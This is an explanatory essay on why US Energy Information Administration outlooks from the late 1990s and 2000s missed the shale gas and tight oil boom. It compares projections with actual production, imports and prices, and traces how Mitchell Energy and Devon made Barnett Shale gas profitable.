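# How United States energy projections missed the shale gas and tight oil boom

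## What was projected, what happened, and what "outside the range" means

The shale boom is the rise in United States natural gas and oil production that began in the second half of the 2000s and was still setting records in 2025. Companies drilled horizontally through shale and other dense rock and used hydraulic fracturing, which means pumping in fluid and sand at high pressure to open cracks in the rock and hold them open. In the 2000s, forecasters in industry and at the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, expected gas output to stay flat or grow slowly, oil output to grow little, gas to stay expensive and imports to rise. Instead, over the next two decades, production of both fuels more than doubled, gas got cheaper, and the country became a net exporter of gas and of petroleum.

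### The size of the reversal

Shale gas is ordinary natural gas found in shale, a rock so impermeable that a well yields too little gas to be worthwhile unless producers fracture the rock. Tight oil is crude oil that producers extract in the same way from shale and other low-permeability rock. It is not the same as oil shale, which producers must heat to get oil. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

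Statisticians measure a country's gas in trillion cubic feet (Tcf) a year and its oil in million barrels a day (mb/d). A barrel is 42 US gallons, or about 159 litres. Trade reports often give gas in billion cubic feet a day, and one billion cubic feet a day equals 0.365 Tcf a year. "Dry" gas is what remains after processing plants remove the liquids. Petroleum includes crude oil, refined products and gas liquids such as propane. Net imports are imports minus exports, so a negative figure means the country is a net exporter.

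The gas production figures below come from EIA's *U.S. Dry Natural Gas Production* (2026) and the trade figures from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

| Gas, Tcf a year | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry gas production | 19.2 | 18.1 | 21.3 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 39.3 |
| Net gas imports | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | −2.7 | −5.8 |

Between 2005 and 2025, the U.S. gas trade balance shifted by 9.4 Tcf, more than half of the country's gas production in 2005. There was little reason in 2005 to expect this from the production record. Annual output had stayed between 17.7 and 19.7 Tcf since 1990, and it did not pass its 1973 peak of 21.7 Tcf until 2011.

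Oil turned just as sharply.

| Oil, mb/d | 2004 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil production | 5.4 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Net petroleum imports | 12.1 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |

The 2004 crude figure is the starting point used in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005); the latest two crude figures are from EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). EIA data show that net petroleum imports rose slightly to 12.5 mb/d in 2005 and then began to fall. The minus signs in the bottom row mean that the United States is a net exporter of petroleum overall, because it sells abroad about 5 mb/d more refined products and gas liquids than it buys. It is still a net importer of crude oil, by 2.2 mb/d in 2025 according to EIA's *U.S. Net Imports by Country*.

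Price is harder to put in a table because outlooks and market reports measure it at different points (the wellhead, a trading hub, the power station gate) and in the dollars of different years. One comparison holds despite these differences. In EIA's *Total Energy Supply and Disposition Summary*, the central projection of late 2005 has the wellhead gas price peaking at $7.62 per thousand cubic feet in 2005 and falling to $4.72 by 2012, both in 2004 dollars. Casey (2026), in *EIA: US natural gas production reached a new record in 2025*, reports that gas at Henry Hub, the Louisiana trading point that serves as the national benchmark, averaged $3.52 per million British thermal units (Btu) in 2025, after rising 60 percent in a year. A thousand cubic feet of gas holds roughly a million Btu, so the two prices are roughly comparable. The 2025 price is below the $4.72 projected for 2012 even before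 adjusting for two decades of inflation.

The trend has continued in 2026. Dry gas production from January to April was 13.2 Tcf, 4 percent more than in the same months of 2025, and net gas exports rose from 1.7 to 2.2 Tcf. Crude production was 13.63 mb/d in February, according to Reuters' *US crude oil output rose to two-month high in February, EIA says* (2026). JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026) reports that in July EIA expected about 13.7 mb/d for the whole year and 14.2 in 2027. The oil trade figures for 2026 are a poor guide to any trend, and those for the full year 2025 are safer to use. Net petroleum exports reached 5.8 mb/d in the week of 22 May, up from 2.4 a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Net Imports of Oil* (2026), which republishes EIA's weekly data. But that was some weeks after the de facto closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had pushed up oil prices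 sharply, according to EIA summaries in EORI's *Latest News* (2026).

### How EIA builds an outlook

US law requires the head of EIA to report every year on trends and projections in energy use and supply. This report is the *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO), and each edition has a year in its name. AEO2006 came out in December 2005, and its projections ran to 2030. According to its preface, federal and state governments, trade associations and private planners used the AEO.

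The projections come from the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), a computer model made of linked modules. Some modules estimate how much energy homes, factories and vehicles would use at given prices. Others estimate how much gas, oil and coal producers would supply at those prices, and others represent the power stations and refineries in between. For each year, the model starts with trial prices, then raises them where demand exceeds supply and lowers them where demand falls short. It repeats the calculation until supply and demand roughly match, then moves on to the next year.

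EIA sets some of the most important quantities outside this balancing, including the path of oil prices and the growth of the economy. The modellers also supply assumptions about how much gas and oil the rock holds and how fast drilling will improve. NEMS can calculate how much more gas a higher price would draw from a given deposit, but it cannot show that a rock everybody had dismissed has become the cheapest source in the country.

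The Reference case is EIA's central run, which assumes that current laws stay unchanged and technology keeps improving at about its historical pace. For AEO2006, the cut-off for laws was 31 October 2005, and EIA left out a proposed tightening of fuel-economy standards for light trucks because it was not yet final. EIA also assumes that temporary tax credits expire on schedule, even if Congress regularly renews them. In the 2006 Reference case, crude oil production rises from 5.42 mb/d in 2004 to 5.88 in 2010 and then stays nearly flat, at 5.86 in 2012.

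A side case is another run of the same model with one assumption or a small group of assumptions changed. AEO2006 had more than 30 side cases, including four prominent ones (lower and higher economic growth, lower and higher energy prices). Recent editions also have a High and a Low Oil and Gas Supply case, in which EIA varies its assumptions about resources and the rate of technical progress. EIA uses side cases to explore what-if questions and does not assign them probabilities.

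EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the agency's projections as statements of "what we believe could happen given specific assumptions", not of what will happen. This fairly describes what the model does. The agency's language was somewhat different in 2005, when the preface to AEO2006 introduced the contents as "long-term forecasts", and some planners probably read them that way too. A company deciding whether to build a terminal for imported LNG needs a view of what gas supply will be.

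EIA never undertook to cover all plausible futures, so an outcome outside the range of its cases does not mean it broke a promise. It does mean that no combination of assumptions EIA ran, varied as far as EIA chose to vary them, produced what actually happened. Anyone who had prepared only for outcomes within the range would have prepared for the wrong thing. EIA's position is a good answer to the charge of bad forecasting, but a weak one to the complaint that the cases were too close together.

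### A test for "outside the range"

The scenario range for a quantity in a given year is the span from the lowest to the highest value across the published cases. It is not a confidence interval, because its width depends on which cases the agency decided to run, and one or two cases can account for most of it. EIA's *Domestic and International Demand Drive Natural Gas Production Growth* (2026) shows that most cases in the 2026 edition have dry gas production in 2050 at 20 to 40 percent above its 2025 level, while the two Oil and Gas Supply cases fall outside that band. Without those two cases, the range would have been much narrower, even though no one would have known any more about gas.

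To compare misses across editions, it helps to measure them in units of the range itself:

overshoot = (outcome − top) / (top − bottom)

In an invented example, the cases for some year run from 20 to 25 Tcf, and production turns out to be 30. The overshoot is (30 − 25) / (25 − 20) = 1, so the outcome is one range width above the highest case. If production had been 23, the result would have been −0.4. Any value between −1 and 0 means that the outcome fell inside the range. For quantities that turned out lower than projected, such as imports and gas prices, the miss is the distance from the bottom of the range down to the outcome, divided by the range width. If the cases for imports ran from 4 to 6 and the outcome was 1, the miss was 1.5 widths on the low side.

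This measure can mislead when the cases are close together. If they had run only from 24 to 25 Tcf, with the same outcome of 30, the overshoot would be 5, although production would still be 5 Tcf, or 20 percent, above the highest case. A large overshoot can therefore mean that something astonishing happened, or merely that the cases were nearly identical, so a report also has to give the gap in Tcf or percent.

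The claim that "the projections missed the boom" is too loose to test, because whether they did depends on the edition. For gas, newer outlooks were not steadily more accurate, and some from the late 1990s came closer to the output of the 2010s than those of the mid-2000s did. An average over all editions would hide these differences.

The choice of variable matters about as much. An outlook can land near total gas production and still be wrong about which rock the gas would come from. Electricity prices stayed close to EIA's Reference case projections in the same years in which gas output ran ahead of nearly all its cases. There is also a more mundane trap in the definitions. Casey's figure for US gas production in 2025 is 118.5 billion cubic feet a day, about 43 Tcf over the year, where the table above has 39.3. Both are right. The larger one is marketed production, which still includes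 the liquids, and anyone who held it against a projection of dry gas would manufacture an overshoot out of nothing. (Revisions to the data are a much smaller worry: between July and August 2026 EIA changed its estimate of dry gas production in 2025 by less than a fiftieth of a percent.)

How serious a miss is also depends on how far ahead the range was projected. Ranges usually widen with distance because small differences in assumed growth compound each year. For example, an outlook might project gas production of 20 to 22 Tcf in 2010 and 20 to 28 Tcf in 2030. If production reaches 29 Tcf in 2030, it exceeds that year's range by an eighth of the range's width, which most people would call a near miss. If it reaches 29 Tcf in 2010, it exceeds the 2010 range by 3.5 times that range's width. It is also already above the 2030 range, with twenty years of possible growth left, so the highest case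 has failed within the first few years of the quarter century it was meant to cover. Exceeding the 2030 range in 2010 is therefore a much worse miss than exceeding it in 2030, even though the formula, applied to the 2030 range alone, gives the same number for both.

However, production could cross a line early in a single high year and later fall back below it, so it matters whether output stayed above it. Oil output in particular follows prices. US crude production fell by 8 percent in 2020, the largest annual drop in EIA's records, because low prices had cut drilling, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production fell by 8% in 2020* (2021). Gas production nearly always stayed above the line. After 2005, annual dry gas production fell only twice, in 2016 and 2020, and by less than 2 percent each time.

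## Gas projections from 1996 to 2008: from expected growth to expected imports

Every edition of the AEO from 1996 to 2002 projected that US gas production would grow into the 2010s. Over the next six editions, EIA removed most of that growth from its projections and instead projected more imports, higher prices and lower consumption. The older editions were more accurate about 2013 output, though partly by luck.

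### Growth at low prices, 1996 to 2002

EIA's *Natural Gas Production, Projected vs. Actual* compares the Reference cases of the 1994 to 2014 editions with actual output through 2013. The table shows two of those years for seven editions, in Tcf of dry gas. The last column, which does not come from EIA, extrapolates each projection to 2020 at its average growth rate between 2005 and 2013.

| Edition | For 2005 | Error | For 2013 | Error | Extended to 2020 |
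|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO1996 | 21.25 | +17.7% | 24.11 | −0.7% | 26.9 |
| AEO1997 | 22.66 | +25.5% | 25.37 | +4.5% | 28.0 |
| AEO1998 | 22.25 | +23.3% | 25.70 | +5.8% | 29.2 |
| AEO1999 | 21.57 | +19.5% | 25.02 | +3.0% | 28.5 |
| AEO2000 | 19.70 | +9.1% | 23.82 | −1.9% | 28.1 |
| AEO2001 | 20.81 | +15.3% | 24.81 | +2.2% | 28.9 |
| AEO2002 | 20.73 | +14.8% | 25.26 | +4.0% | 30.0 |
| Outcome | 18.05 | | 24.28 | | 33.8 |

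All seven editions projected 2013 very accurately, coming within 6 percent, and the 1996 edition missed by less than 1 percent seventeen years ahead. Their projections for 2005, a year much closer to publication, were 9 to 25 percent too high. Hurricanes shut wells in the Gulf of Mexico that year, which explains some of the gap, but six of the seven projections for 2004 were also more than 10 percent too high.

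Testing the seven projections against 2013 makes them look more accurate than they were, because actual output happened to reach the projected levels in about 2012. EIA had projected nearly steady growth of 1.4 to 2.5 percent a year. Actual output stayed flat, dipped, and then rose by 6.2 Tcf between 2005 and 2013, compared with projected increases of 2.7 to 4.5 Tcf. The projections were 5 to 16 percent too high in 2010 and, if extended, 11 to 20 percent too low in 2020.

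The 2002 edition was roughly right about the price of gas in 2013 as well as the volume. Both it and the 2001 edition projected a wellhead price of a little over $3 per thousand cubic feet in 2020, in dollars of about 2000. The Henry Hub price averaged about $3.70 per million Btu in 2013, which is less than $3 in 2000 dollars.

He would have looked for the gas in the wrong rock. The extra output in these editions came largely from conventional fields on land and in the Gulf, from coalbeds, and from tight sands, which are dense sandstones that companies had been fracturing for decades. Shale was a minor item. It was still in second place in April 2008, when a presentation by EIA had tight sands dominating unconventional gas production through 2030, with shale growing rapidly behind them. ("Unconventional" is EIA's heading for gas from tight sands, coalbeds and shale together.)

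Were the early outlooks right for the wrong reasons, then? Mostly, I would not go quite as far as calling it coincidence.

 

In the early editions, EIA assumed that the country still held a great deal of gas, and that steady technical progress would let companies produce it at around $3. This assumption proved correct, but EIA abandoned it in the years that followed. EIA had also not foreseen when the gas would become available at that price, or which rock it would come from.

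### The turn to scarcity

Gas output peaked at 19.6 Tcf in 2001 and had fallen 8 percent by 2005, even though prices had risen and companies were drilling more. Meanwhile, power companies had built many gas-fired plants, expecting gas to stay cheap.

On 10 June 2003, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that gas for July delivery had closed at $6.31 per million Btu, up from $3.65 a year earlier. He said that more drilling had done little to raise output, that Canada could send little more gas, and that the United States had too few terminals to draw on gas from overseas. He called for a major expansion of LNG import capacity so that a domestic shortage would attract cargoes from the world market. Without that access, he argued, a shortage in North America could only cause a price spike.

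Three months later the National Petroleum Council, which advises the Secretary of Energy and draws its members largely from the oil and gas industry, published *Balancing Natural Gas Policy*. The council concluded that North America's traditional producing areas could cover about 75 percent of long-term US needs, and that LNG and Arctic gas could meet another 20 to 25 percent, at higher cost and after long delays.

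The council set out two scenarios. In Reactive Path, governments keep encouraging gas use while restricting where companies can drill, and prices stay high. In Balanced Future, governments open more land to drilling and speed up permits, users save more energy and can switch fuels more easily, and prices are lower. The council estimated that a balanced policy could save consumers $1 trillion over twenty years. The scenarios differ mainly in government policy, and neither has American producers supplying the whole country with gas left over to export.

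These scenarios remained a benchmark for some time. Benneche's *EIA AEO2006, AEO2004, NPC, and Other Recent Natural Gas Projections* (2005) compared them with two editions of the AEO and seven other recent forecasts. The scale on its chart of total production in 2015 and 2025 ends at 30 Tcf, but actual production in 2025 was 39.3 Tcf.

In its 2002 edition, EIA projected that gas production in 2013 would be 25.3 Tcf. The projections in the next six editions were 23.2, 21.3, 21.1, 19.6, 19.3 and 19.4 Tcf, a total cut of nearly a quarter. The National Insulation Association's *Annual Energy Outlook*, a trade-magazine account of the 2004 edition, describes how the new view of gas prices and the amount of gas-fired capacity just finished or on the way also changed expectations for the power sector.

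EIA at first made up for lower projected production with increasing imports. The 2005 edition projected LNG imports of 6.4 Tcf in 2025. A year later, EIA cut that figure to 4.1 Tcf because it expected growing demand in other countries to leave less LNG for the United States and raise its price. It also raised its projected wellhead prices for 2016 to 2025 by about 30 to 60 cents, mainly because exploration and development had become more expensive. With less gas expected from both domestic production and imports, EIA lowered its projection of consumption in 2025 by 3.7 Tcf, to 27.0 Tcf.

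Coal replaced gas for much of the projected new power generation. In the 2006 Reference case, EIA (2006) projects that companies will add 154 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity by 2030, but only 130 of gas-fired capacity. Gas use in power stations peaks in 2019 and then declines.

EIA's downward revisions were understandable. By 2005, nearly all of its projections from the previous decade had proved too high for recent years. The lower projections were also accurate at first, and the 2007 edition was within 1 percent of actual output in both 2006 and 2007. But the lower projections showed output staying flat, and they were wrong for much longer than the earlier projections of rising output, which had been too high at the start.

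### Terminals for gas from abroad

Energy companies responded to the same prices by proposing dozens of LNG import terminals, only some of which EIA included in its 2006 Reference case. It included two that Cheniere Energy was already building, at Freeport in Texas (1.5 billion cubic feet a day) and in Cameron Parish, Louisiana (2.6 billion). It also included expansions at three of the four existing terminals, at Lake Charles in Louisiana (1.1 billion), Cove Point in Maryland (0.8 billion) and Elba Island in Georgia (0.54 billion). Together, these five projects would add about 2.4 Tcf a year to the 1.4 Tcf of capacity that existed in 2004. EIA assumed that further terminals would serve the Gulf Coast, Southern California, Florida and New England, bringing total capacity to 4.9 Tcf in 2015 and 5.8 Tcf in 2030.

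EIA's *Oil and Natural Gas* (2007), the fuel chapter of the next edition, AEO2007, raised the projection of LNG import capacity to 6.5 Tcf in 2030. In January 2007, EIA also published a ten-page study, *U.S. LNG Imports - The Next Wave*. By the 2008 edition, much of the construction was nearly complete, and EIA (2008) projected that capacity would grow from 1.5 Tcf in 2006 to 5.2 Tcf in 2009 and stay there until 2030.

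LNG imports grew more slowly than EIA had expected. In December 2005 it projected net LNG imports of 1.38 Tcf for 2007. The actual figure was a record, but only 0.8 Tcf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Gas Markets* (2008). EIA then lowered its projections. AEO2008 projected that the terminals would run at less than a quarter of their capacity in 2010 and at little more than half in 2030, when net LNG imports would reach 2.8 Tcf. So even before shale gas had affected anyone's plans for LNG, the official outlook showed much of the new capacity standing idle. EIA attributed this to competition from buyers in other countries.

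### The side cases for 2030

The table gives the side-case results for 2030 from AEO2006, AEO2007 and AEO2008. The figures come from the gas chapters of the three editions, the side-case appendix of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008* (2008), and EIA's *Limited Electricity Generation Supply and Limited Natural Gas Supply Cases* (2008). Volumes are in Tcf. Prices are at the wellhead, per thousand cubic feet, in 2004 dollars for AEO2006, 2005 dollars for AEO2007 and 2006 dollars for AEO2008. A dash means EIA's gas chapter gives no figure, and ≈ marks values calculated from percentages or components.

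| Case | Production | Net imports | LNG imports | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2006 Reference | 20.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | $5.92 |
| Rapid technology | 24.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | $5.20 |
| Slow technology | 18.8 | 6.4 | 5.3 | $6.36 |
| High price | 21.2 | – | 1.9 | $7.71 |
| Low price | 21.4 | – | 7.4 | $4.97 |
| High LNG supply | 19.1 | – | 9.6 | $5.35 |
| Low LNG supply | 22.0 | – | 1.3 | $6.36 |
| AEO2007 Reference | ≈20.5 | ≈5.5 | 4.5 | $5.98 |
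| Rapid technology | ≈23.4 | – | – | $5.21 |
| Slow technology | ≈18.6 | – | – | $6.32 |
| High price | – | – | 2.3 | $7.63 |
| Low price | – | – | 7.5 | $5.06 |
| AEO2008 Reference | 19.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | $6.63 |
| Rapid technology | 20.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | $6.11 |
| Slow technology | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | $7.10 |
| High price | – | – | 1.7 | $7.77 |
| Low price | – | – | 4.5 | $5.49 |
| High LNG supply | 16.9 | 8.3 | 8.5 | $5.52 |
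| Low LNG supply | 20.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | $6.92 |
| Low commodity cost | 18.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 | $6.30 |
| High commodity cost | 20.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | $7.12 |
| Limited gas supply | 17.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | $9.61 |
| Limited electricity supply | 21.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | $7.57 |
| Both limits combined | 18.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | $12.55 |

How much the range narrowed before the boom depends on which cases are counted. The gap in production between the slow and rapid technology cases was 5.6 Tcf in AEO2006, about 4.8 in AEO2007 and only 2.2 in AEO2008. Across all the cases with a production figure, the range shrank much less, from 5.6 Tcf in AEO2006 to 4.8 in AEO2008, because the 2008 edition added several cases that raised or lowered output for reasons other than technology. More importantly, the whole range moved down between those two editions. Its top fell from 24.4 to 21.6 Tcf, and its bottom from 18.8 to 16.9. Anyone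 who used the highest case to judge how much gas the country might produce had a lower figure in 2008 than in 2006, just as output was beginning to grow.

The difference in projected production between the technology cases and the Reference case shrank, even though EIA varied the pace of progress by the same 50 percent each time. In the model, extra production requires either higher consumption or lower imports. The rapid technology case of AEO2006 has 3.6 Tcf more production than the Reference case. Consumers use about 2.5 Tcf of this, and the rest replaces imports. In the same case of AEO2008, production rises by only about 1.2 Tcf, with consumption 0.8 Tcf higher and imports less than 0.5 Tcf lower. By then EIA projected less gas use by power stations and fewer imports that could be replaced. No case includes companies converting import terminals to export the surplus.

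The price cases barely widen the range of projected production. In AEO2006, both the high and the low price case have slightly more output than the Reference case, because EIA paired higher prices with a smaller gas resource and lower prices with a larger one, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The two cases differ much more in gas use in power stations, which ranges from 4.0 to 9.9 Tcf, and in LNG imports, which range from 1.9 to 7.4 Tcf.

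EIA was most openly uncertain about LNG imports. Its projections of them for 2030 vary by 8.3 Tcf across the cases in AEO2006 and by 7.5 Tcf in AEO2008, more than its projections of domestic production do in either edition. In AEO2008, the lowest production projection, 16.9 Tcf, comes from a case in which American producers cut back because LNG imports are high. The highest, 21.6 Tcf, comes from a case in which power companies cannot build coal plants without carbon capture and have to burn more gas. The cases that vary technology, which turned out to matter most, fall in the middle of the range.

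EIA expected unconventional gas production to grow, but slowly. Its 2008 Reference case projected an increase from 8.5 Tcf in 2006 to 9.5 Tcf in 2030. The rapid technology case projected 11.1 Tcf in 2030, still less than a third above the 2006 level.

The AEO2008 cases barely differed in the near term. The technology, LNG and commodity cost cases all projected 2010 production between 19.2 and 19.5 Tcf. This narrow range is partly reasonable, since wells and pipelines take time to build, but it did not allow for the possibility that the industry could raise output quickly.

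### Worries about too little gas

Most of the new cases in these years explored shortage. The 2005 edition included a "Restricted Natural Gas Supply Case", and in 2008 EIA added the three "limited" cases at the bottom of the table. The limited gas supply case assumes no Arctic pipeline before 2030, gross LNG imports held at 1.0 Tcf a year from 2009, a domestic resource 15 percent smaller than in the Reference case, and technology improving at half the usual rate. The limited electricity supply case restricts coal, nuclear power and renewables, so more electricity has to come from gas. The third case combines both sets of limits, and the wellhead price reaches $12.55 in 2030, nearly twice the Reference case price.

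That combined case partly resembles what happened. Nobody built an Arctic pipeline, LNG imports stayed below 1 Tcf a year, and power companies almost stopped building coal plants in the 2010s. EIA's modelling gave good reason in 2008 to expect that these three conditions would make gas very expensive. But the case's assumptions about the gas resource and technology were wrong in direction, and those two factors outweighed everything else.

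There was no similar effort for abundant supply. The closest cases were the rapid technology case and the low price case, and in both the wellhead gas price stays at or above $4.97, well above the 2025 price.

The United States is also not a net exporter of gas in any of the cases in the table. The lowest projection of net imports for 2030 is 1.6 Tcf, in the low LNG supply case of AEO2008. In the cases where EIA gives no figure for net imports, consumption exceeds production. In the high price case of AEO2006, for example, the country uses about 24.0 Tcf and produces 21.2 Tcf. The only negative figure in the 2008 cases is for net pipeline imports, which are −0.2 Tcf with high LNG supply. In that case, the country receives so much LNG that it sends slightly more gas to its neighbours by pipe than it takes from them. Actual net exports were 5.8 Tcf in 2025, a difference of more than 7 Tcf from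 the lowest net import projection for 2030.

### The pipeline from Alaska

All three Reference cases relied on a pipeline to bring gas from Alaska's North Slope to the other states. Oil companies had found large amounts of gas there decades earlier but had no way to sell it. The projected opening slipped from 2015 in AEO2006 to 2018 in AEO2007 and 2020 in AEO2008. No pipeline had opened by 2020.

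In the Reference case of EIA's 2008 tables, national production rises from 18.5 Tcf in 2006 to 19.4 Tcf in 2030, but all of the growth comes from Alaska, where it depends on one very large construction project. Alaska's production rises from 0.4 to 2.0 Tcf, while production in the rest of the country falls slowly from 18.1 to 17.4 Tcf. The highest case in that edition also depends on Alaska, which supplies 2.4 of its 21.6 Tcf.

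EIA knew that the Alaska pipeline was doubtful. In its discussion of the limited cases, it estimated nine years for permits, design and construction, and listed what could push completion beyond 2030: higher costs, state taxes, environmental objections, slow approvals and the concerns of native peoples. AEO2006 projected that a companion project in Canada, from the Mackenzie Delta, would open in 2011, and AEO2007 moved the date to 2012. In 2008 EIA dropped that project from the Reference case because its costs had risen too far for the projected gas prices. EIA kept the Alaska pipeline because it would pay for itself at Reference case prices, which were high because EIA expected gas to be scarce. If gas from elsewhere became cheap, the pipeline would lose its market, so the country was unlikely to get both sources of supply.

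### The same view in Paris

The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of industrial countries, used a different model from EIA's but also expected US gas production to stay roughly flat for a generation. Its *World Energy Outlook 2008*, published in November 2008, projected that production would fall by 0.1 percent a year to 2030, or about 2 percent in total, while EIA's Reference case of the same year projected growth of 0.2 percent a year.

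The Congressional Research Service noted in May 2008 that onshore gas production had already grown in 2007 in the Rocky Mountains and in the Barnett Shale of Texas. It also noted EIA's short-term forecast that national output would rise by almost 3 percent in 2008, and the actual increase was 4.6 percent.

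## How shale gas became worth producing, from the 1970s to 2008

Mitchell Energy took about two decades to turn the Barnett Shale of northern Texas into a profitable gas field, and output there was already climbing in 2007. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Mitchell opts to go it alone as niche gas player* (2000), the company's president, W.D. Stevens, says that everybody had known about the gas for fifty years, but "we just didn't know how to produce it economically".

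### Why an ordinary well fails in shale

Geologists measure permeability, the ease with which fluids pass through rock, in darcies. A decent conventional gas sandstone has a permeability of a few hundredths of a darcy. In 1998, Kuuskraa, Koperna and colleagues used the production histories of Barnett wells to estimate the shale's permeability at 2 to 3 millionths of a darcy, roughly ten thousand times lower (*Barnett shale rising star in Fort Worth basin*).

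Darcy's law, in a simplified form for steady flow, shows what an engineer can do about this:

q = k × A × Δp / (μ × L)

Here q is the flow of gas into the well, k the permeability of the rock, A the area of rock face through which the gas enters, Δp the difference in pressure between the rock and the well, μ the viscosity of the gas, and L the distance the gas has to travel. A company can't change the rock's natural permeability or pressure, but it can enlarge the area and shorten the distance by fracturing the rock.

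To fracture a well, a crew lines the hole with steel pipe, cements the pipe in place and blasts small holes through it at the depth of the shale. Pumps then force in fluid and sand until the rock splits. When the fluid flows back, the sand stays in the cracks.

Fracturing greatly increases the area of rock open to a well. A borehole eight inches wide that passes through 300 feet of shale touches about 630 square feet of rock. A crack of the same height that reaches 200 feet out on either side exposes about 240,000 square feet on its two faces, nearly 400 times as much. Even so, a single fractured vertical well leaves most of the gas behind. Kuuskraa and colleagues found that cracks in the Barnett reached about 200 feet and that each well drained 10 to 30 acres, whereas engineers had first assumed 1,200 feet and 320 acres (half a square mile).

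A horizontal well starts out vertical and then bends to run along inside the shale layer. Without fracturing, it exposes little rock. 3,000 feet of the same borehole touches about 6,300 square feet, under 3 percent of what the one crack exposes. But a company can make many cracks along the well's length. Ten cracks of the size above would expose 2.4 million square feet from one well, and because they lie close together, the gas between them has only a short distance to travel to reach one.

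The same geometry explains why shale wells decline so steeply. Gas next to the cracks arrives first and later gas comes from further away, so the flow falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time. After sixteen months it is about a quarter of what it was after one. Eventually the drained zones of neighbouring cracks meet, and output then falls faster. UT Austin's *UT Researchers Use Simple Scaling Theory to Better Predict Gas Production* describes a theory that uses only the time at which the zones meet and the amount of gas originally in place. In 2,057 horizontal Barnett wells where the zones had met, output followed the predicted curve.

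### Federal research and the tax credit

In the 1970s, federal price ceilings on gas sold across state lines discouraged producers from looking for more, and by 1975 pipelines were cutting deliveries by 30 percent of interstate demand. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) traces the government's interest in shale to this shortage.

Research on the shales of the eastern states began in 1976. Small companies had tapped these shales since the 1920s with simple and ineffective methods. The Department of Energy spent $137 million (in 1999 dollars) on the research from 1978 to 1992. An earlier federal agency, private firms and the Gas Research Institute, an industry body funded by a levy on interstate gas, added about $85 million. The programme measured how much gas the eastern shales held, introduced large-scale fracturing there and tested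 foam as a fracturing fluid. In 1986 it drilled a horizontal shale well with seven separately fractured sections. National laboratories also developed microseismic mapping, which uses instruments in a nearby well to detect faint tremors from cracking rock and locate the cracks.

Meanwhile, Congress increased what producers could earn from shale gas. It lifted price controls on gas from eastern shale in 1979, and in the early 1980s gas exempt from the controls sold for more than twice the regulated price. In 1980 Congress added a tax credit for unconventional fuels. For shale gas, the credit was worth 52 cents per thousand cubic feet at first and 94 cents by 1992, when gas usually sold for between $1.50 and $2.50 at the wellhead. Only wells begun before the end of 1992 qualified, but producers could claim the credit on gas from those wells until the end of 2002.

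US shale gas output grew from 70 billion cubic feet (bcf) in 1978 to 380 bcf in 1998, when it was still only about 2 percent of national gas production.

Horizontal drilling came to shale gas from oil production. The French company Elf Aquitaine showed with four wells between 1980 and 1983 that it could be profitable, and BP then used it in Alaska. In 1990, over 99 percent of the horizontal wells that American companies drilled were in oil-bearing rock.

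### Mitchell Energy in the Barnett, 1981 to 2001

Mitchell Energy drilled its first Barnett well in 1981 to find more gas for its large processing plant and its long-term contract to supply an interstate pipeline. It expected the shallower fields that fed both to run down within a decade or so. Wang and Krupnick, who rely largely on a history by Dan Steward, a geologist and former Mitchell executive, report that the contract paid about $1.25 per thousand cubic feet more than the open market.

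The first trials were fairly cheap because Mitchell only had to deepen wells it was already drilling to reach shallower gas. If a well failed in the shale, the company could still produce gas from the rock above. By the end of 1986, Mitchell had deepened 41 wells and completed 20 of them in the Barnett, and in 1987 it judged one of those 20 commercial. It kept investing, and by 1997 it had put in about $250 million without earning it back. Few other companies followed. By 1995, Mitchell had completed 264 Barnett wells, while its eight competitors had completed 20 in total.

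Mitchell first fractured its wells with foam, copying the practice in the eastern shales. By 1986 it had settled on very large treatments with water thickened into a gel, which can carry a great deal of sand. Each treatment cost $350,000 to $450,000, nearly half the cost of the well. In 1996, engineers looking for savings pumped a treatment with far too little gel to carry its sand properly, and the well turned out to be excellent. The next year they tried replacing the gel with "slick water", which is water with an additive that reduces friction.

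Companies had fractured wells with water in the 1950s, before gels became standard. Slick water is thinner than gel, so it gets into smaller fissures, and it leaves no residue to clog them. However, it carries little sand, and engineers generally agreed that a good treatment placed as much sand as the company could afford. Another operator, UPR, had succeeded with slick water in a sandstone in East Texas, and a Mitchell engineer went to look at UPR's data before the first trial.

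In September 1999, Oil & Gas Journal's *Mitchell hikes Barnett shale reserves, Fort Worth basin output in N. Texas* reported that Mitchell was using about a tenth as much sand as before, with equal or better output, and saving about $140,000 a well. Its development cost fell from 64 to 47 cents per thousand cubic feet. The savings also made it worthwhile to fracture the thinner upper part of the Barnett, which added about 0.25 billion cubic feet to what each well would recover.

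Early in 1999 Mitchell also learned that the field had 2.5 to 3 times as much gas in place as the company had estimated in 1991. A geologist it had hired for his knowledge of Chevron's Barnett data suspected that the estimate was too low, and new measurements confirmed this. The 1991 estimate had come from a joint project with the Gas Research Institute, so in this case collective research probably slowed the field's development.

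### Devon and the horizontal wells

Mitchell drilled more than 800 vertical Barnett wells but attempted only four horizontal ones. The first was a 1991 joint venture with the Gas Research Institute that, according to AAPG Wiki, was neither an economic nor a full technical success. Two more in 1998 worked mechanically but were not profitable, and Mitchell gave up on the fourth in 2000 after spending over half a million dollars.

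Devon Energy, a larger independent producer, bought Mitchell for $3.5 billion in January 2002 and drilled five horizontal wells that year. Three were in proven parts of the field and began producing at more than 3.5 times the average initial rate of Mitchell's recent vertical wells. The other two were in areas where Mitchell had never drilled a commercially successful well. The rock beneath the Barnett is full of water, and those areas have no solid limestone in between to stop cracks from reaching it. These two wells still began producing at 2.5 and 3.3 times Mitchell's average.

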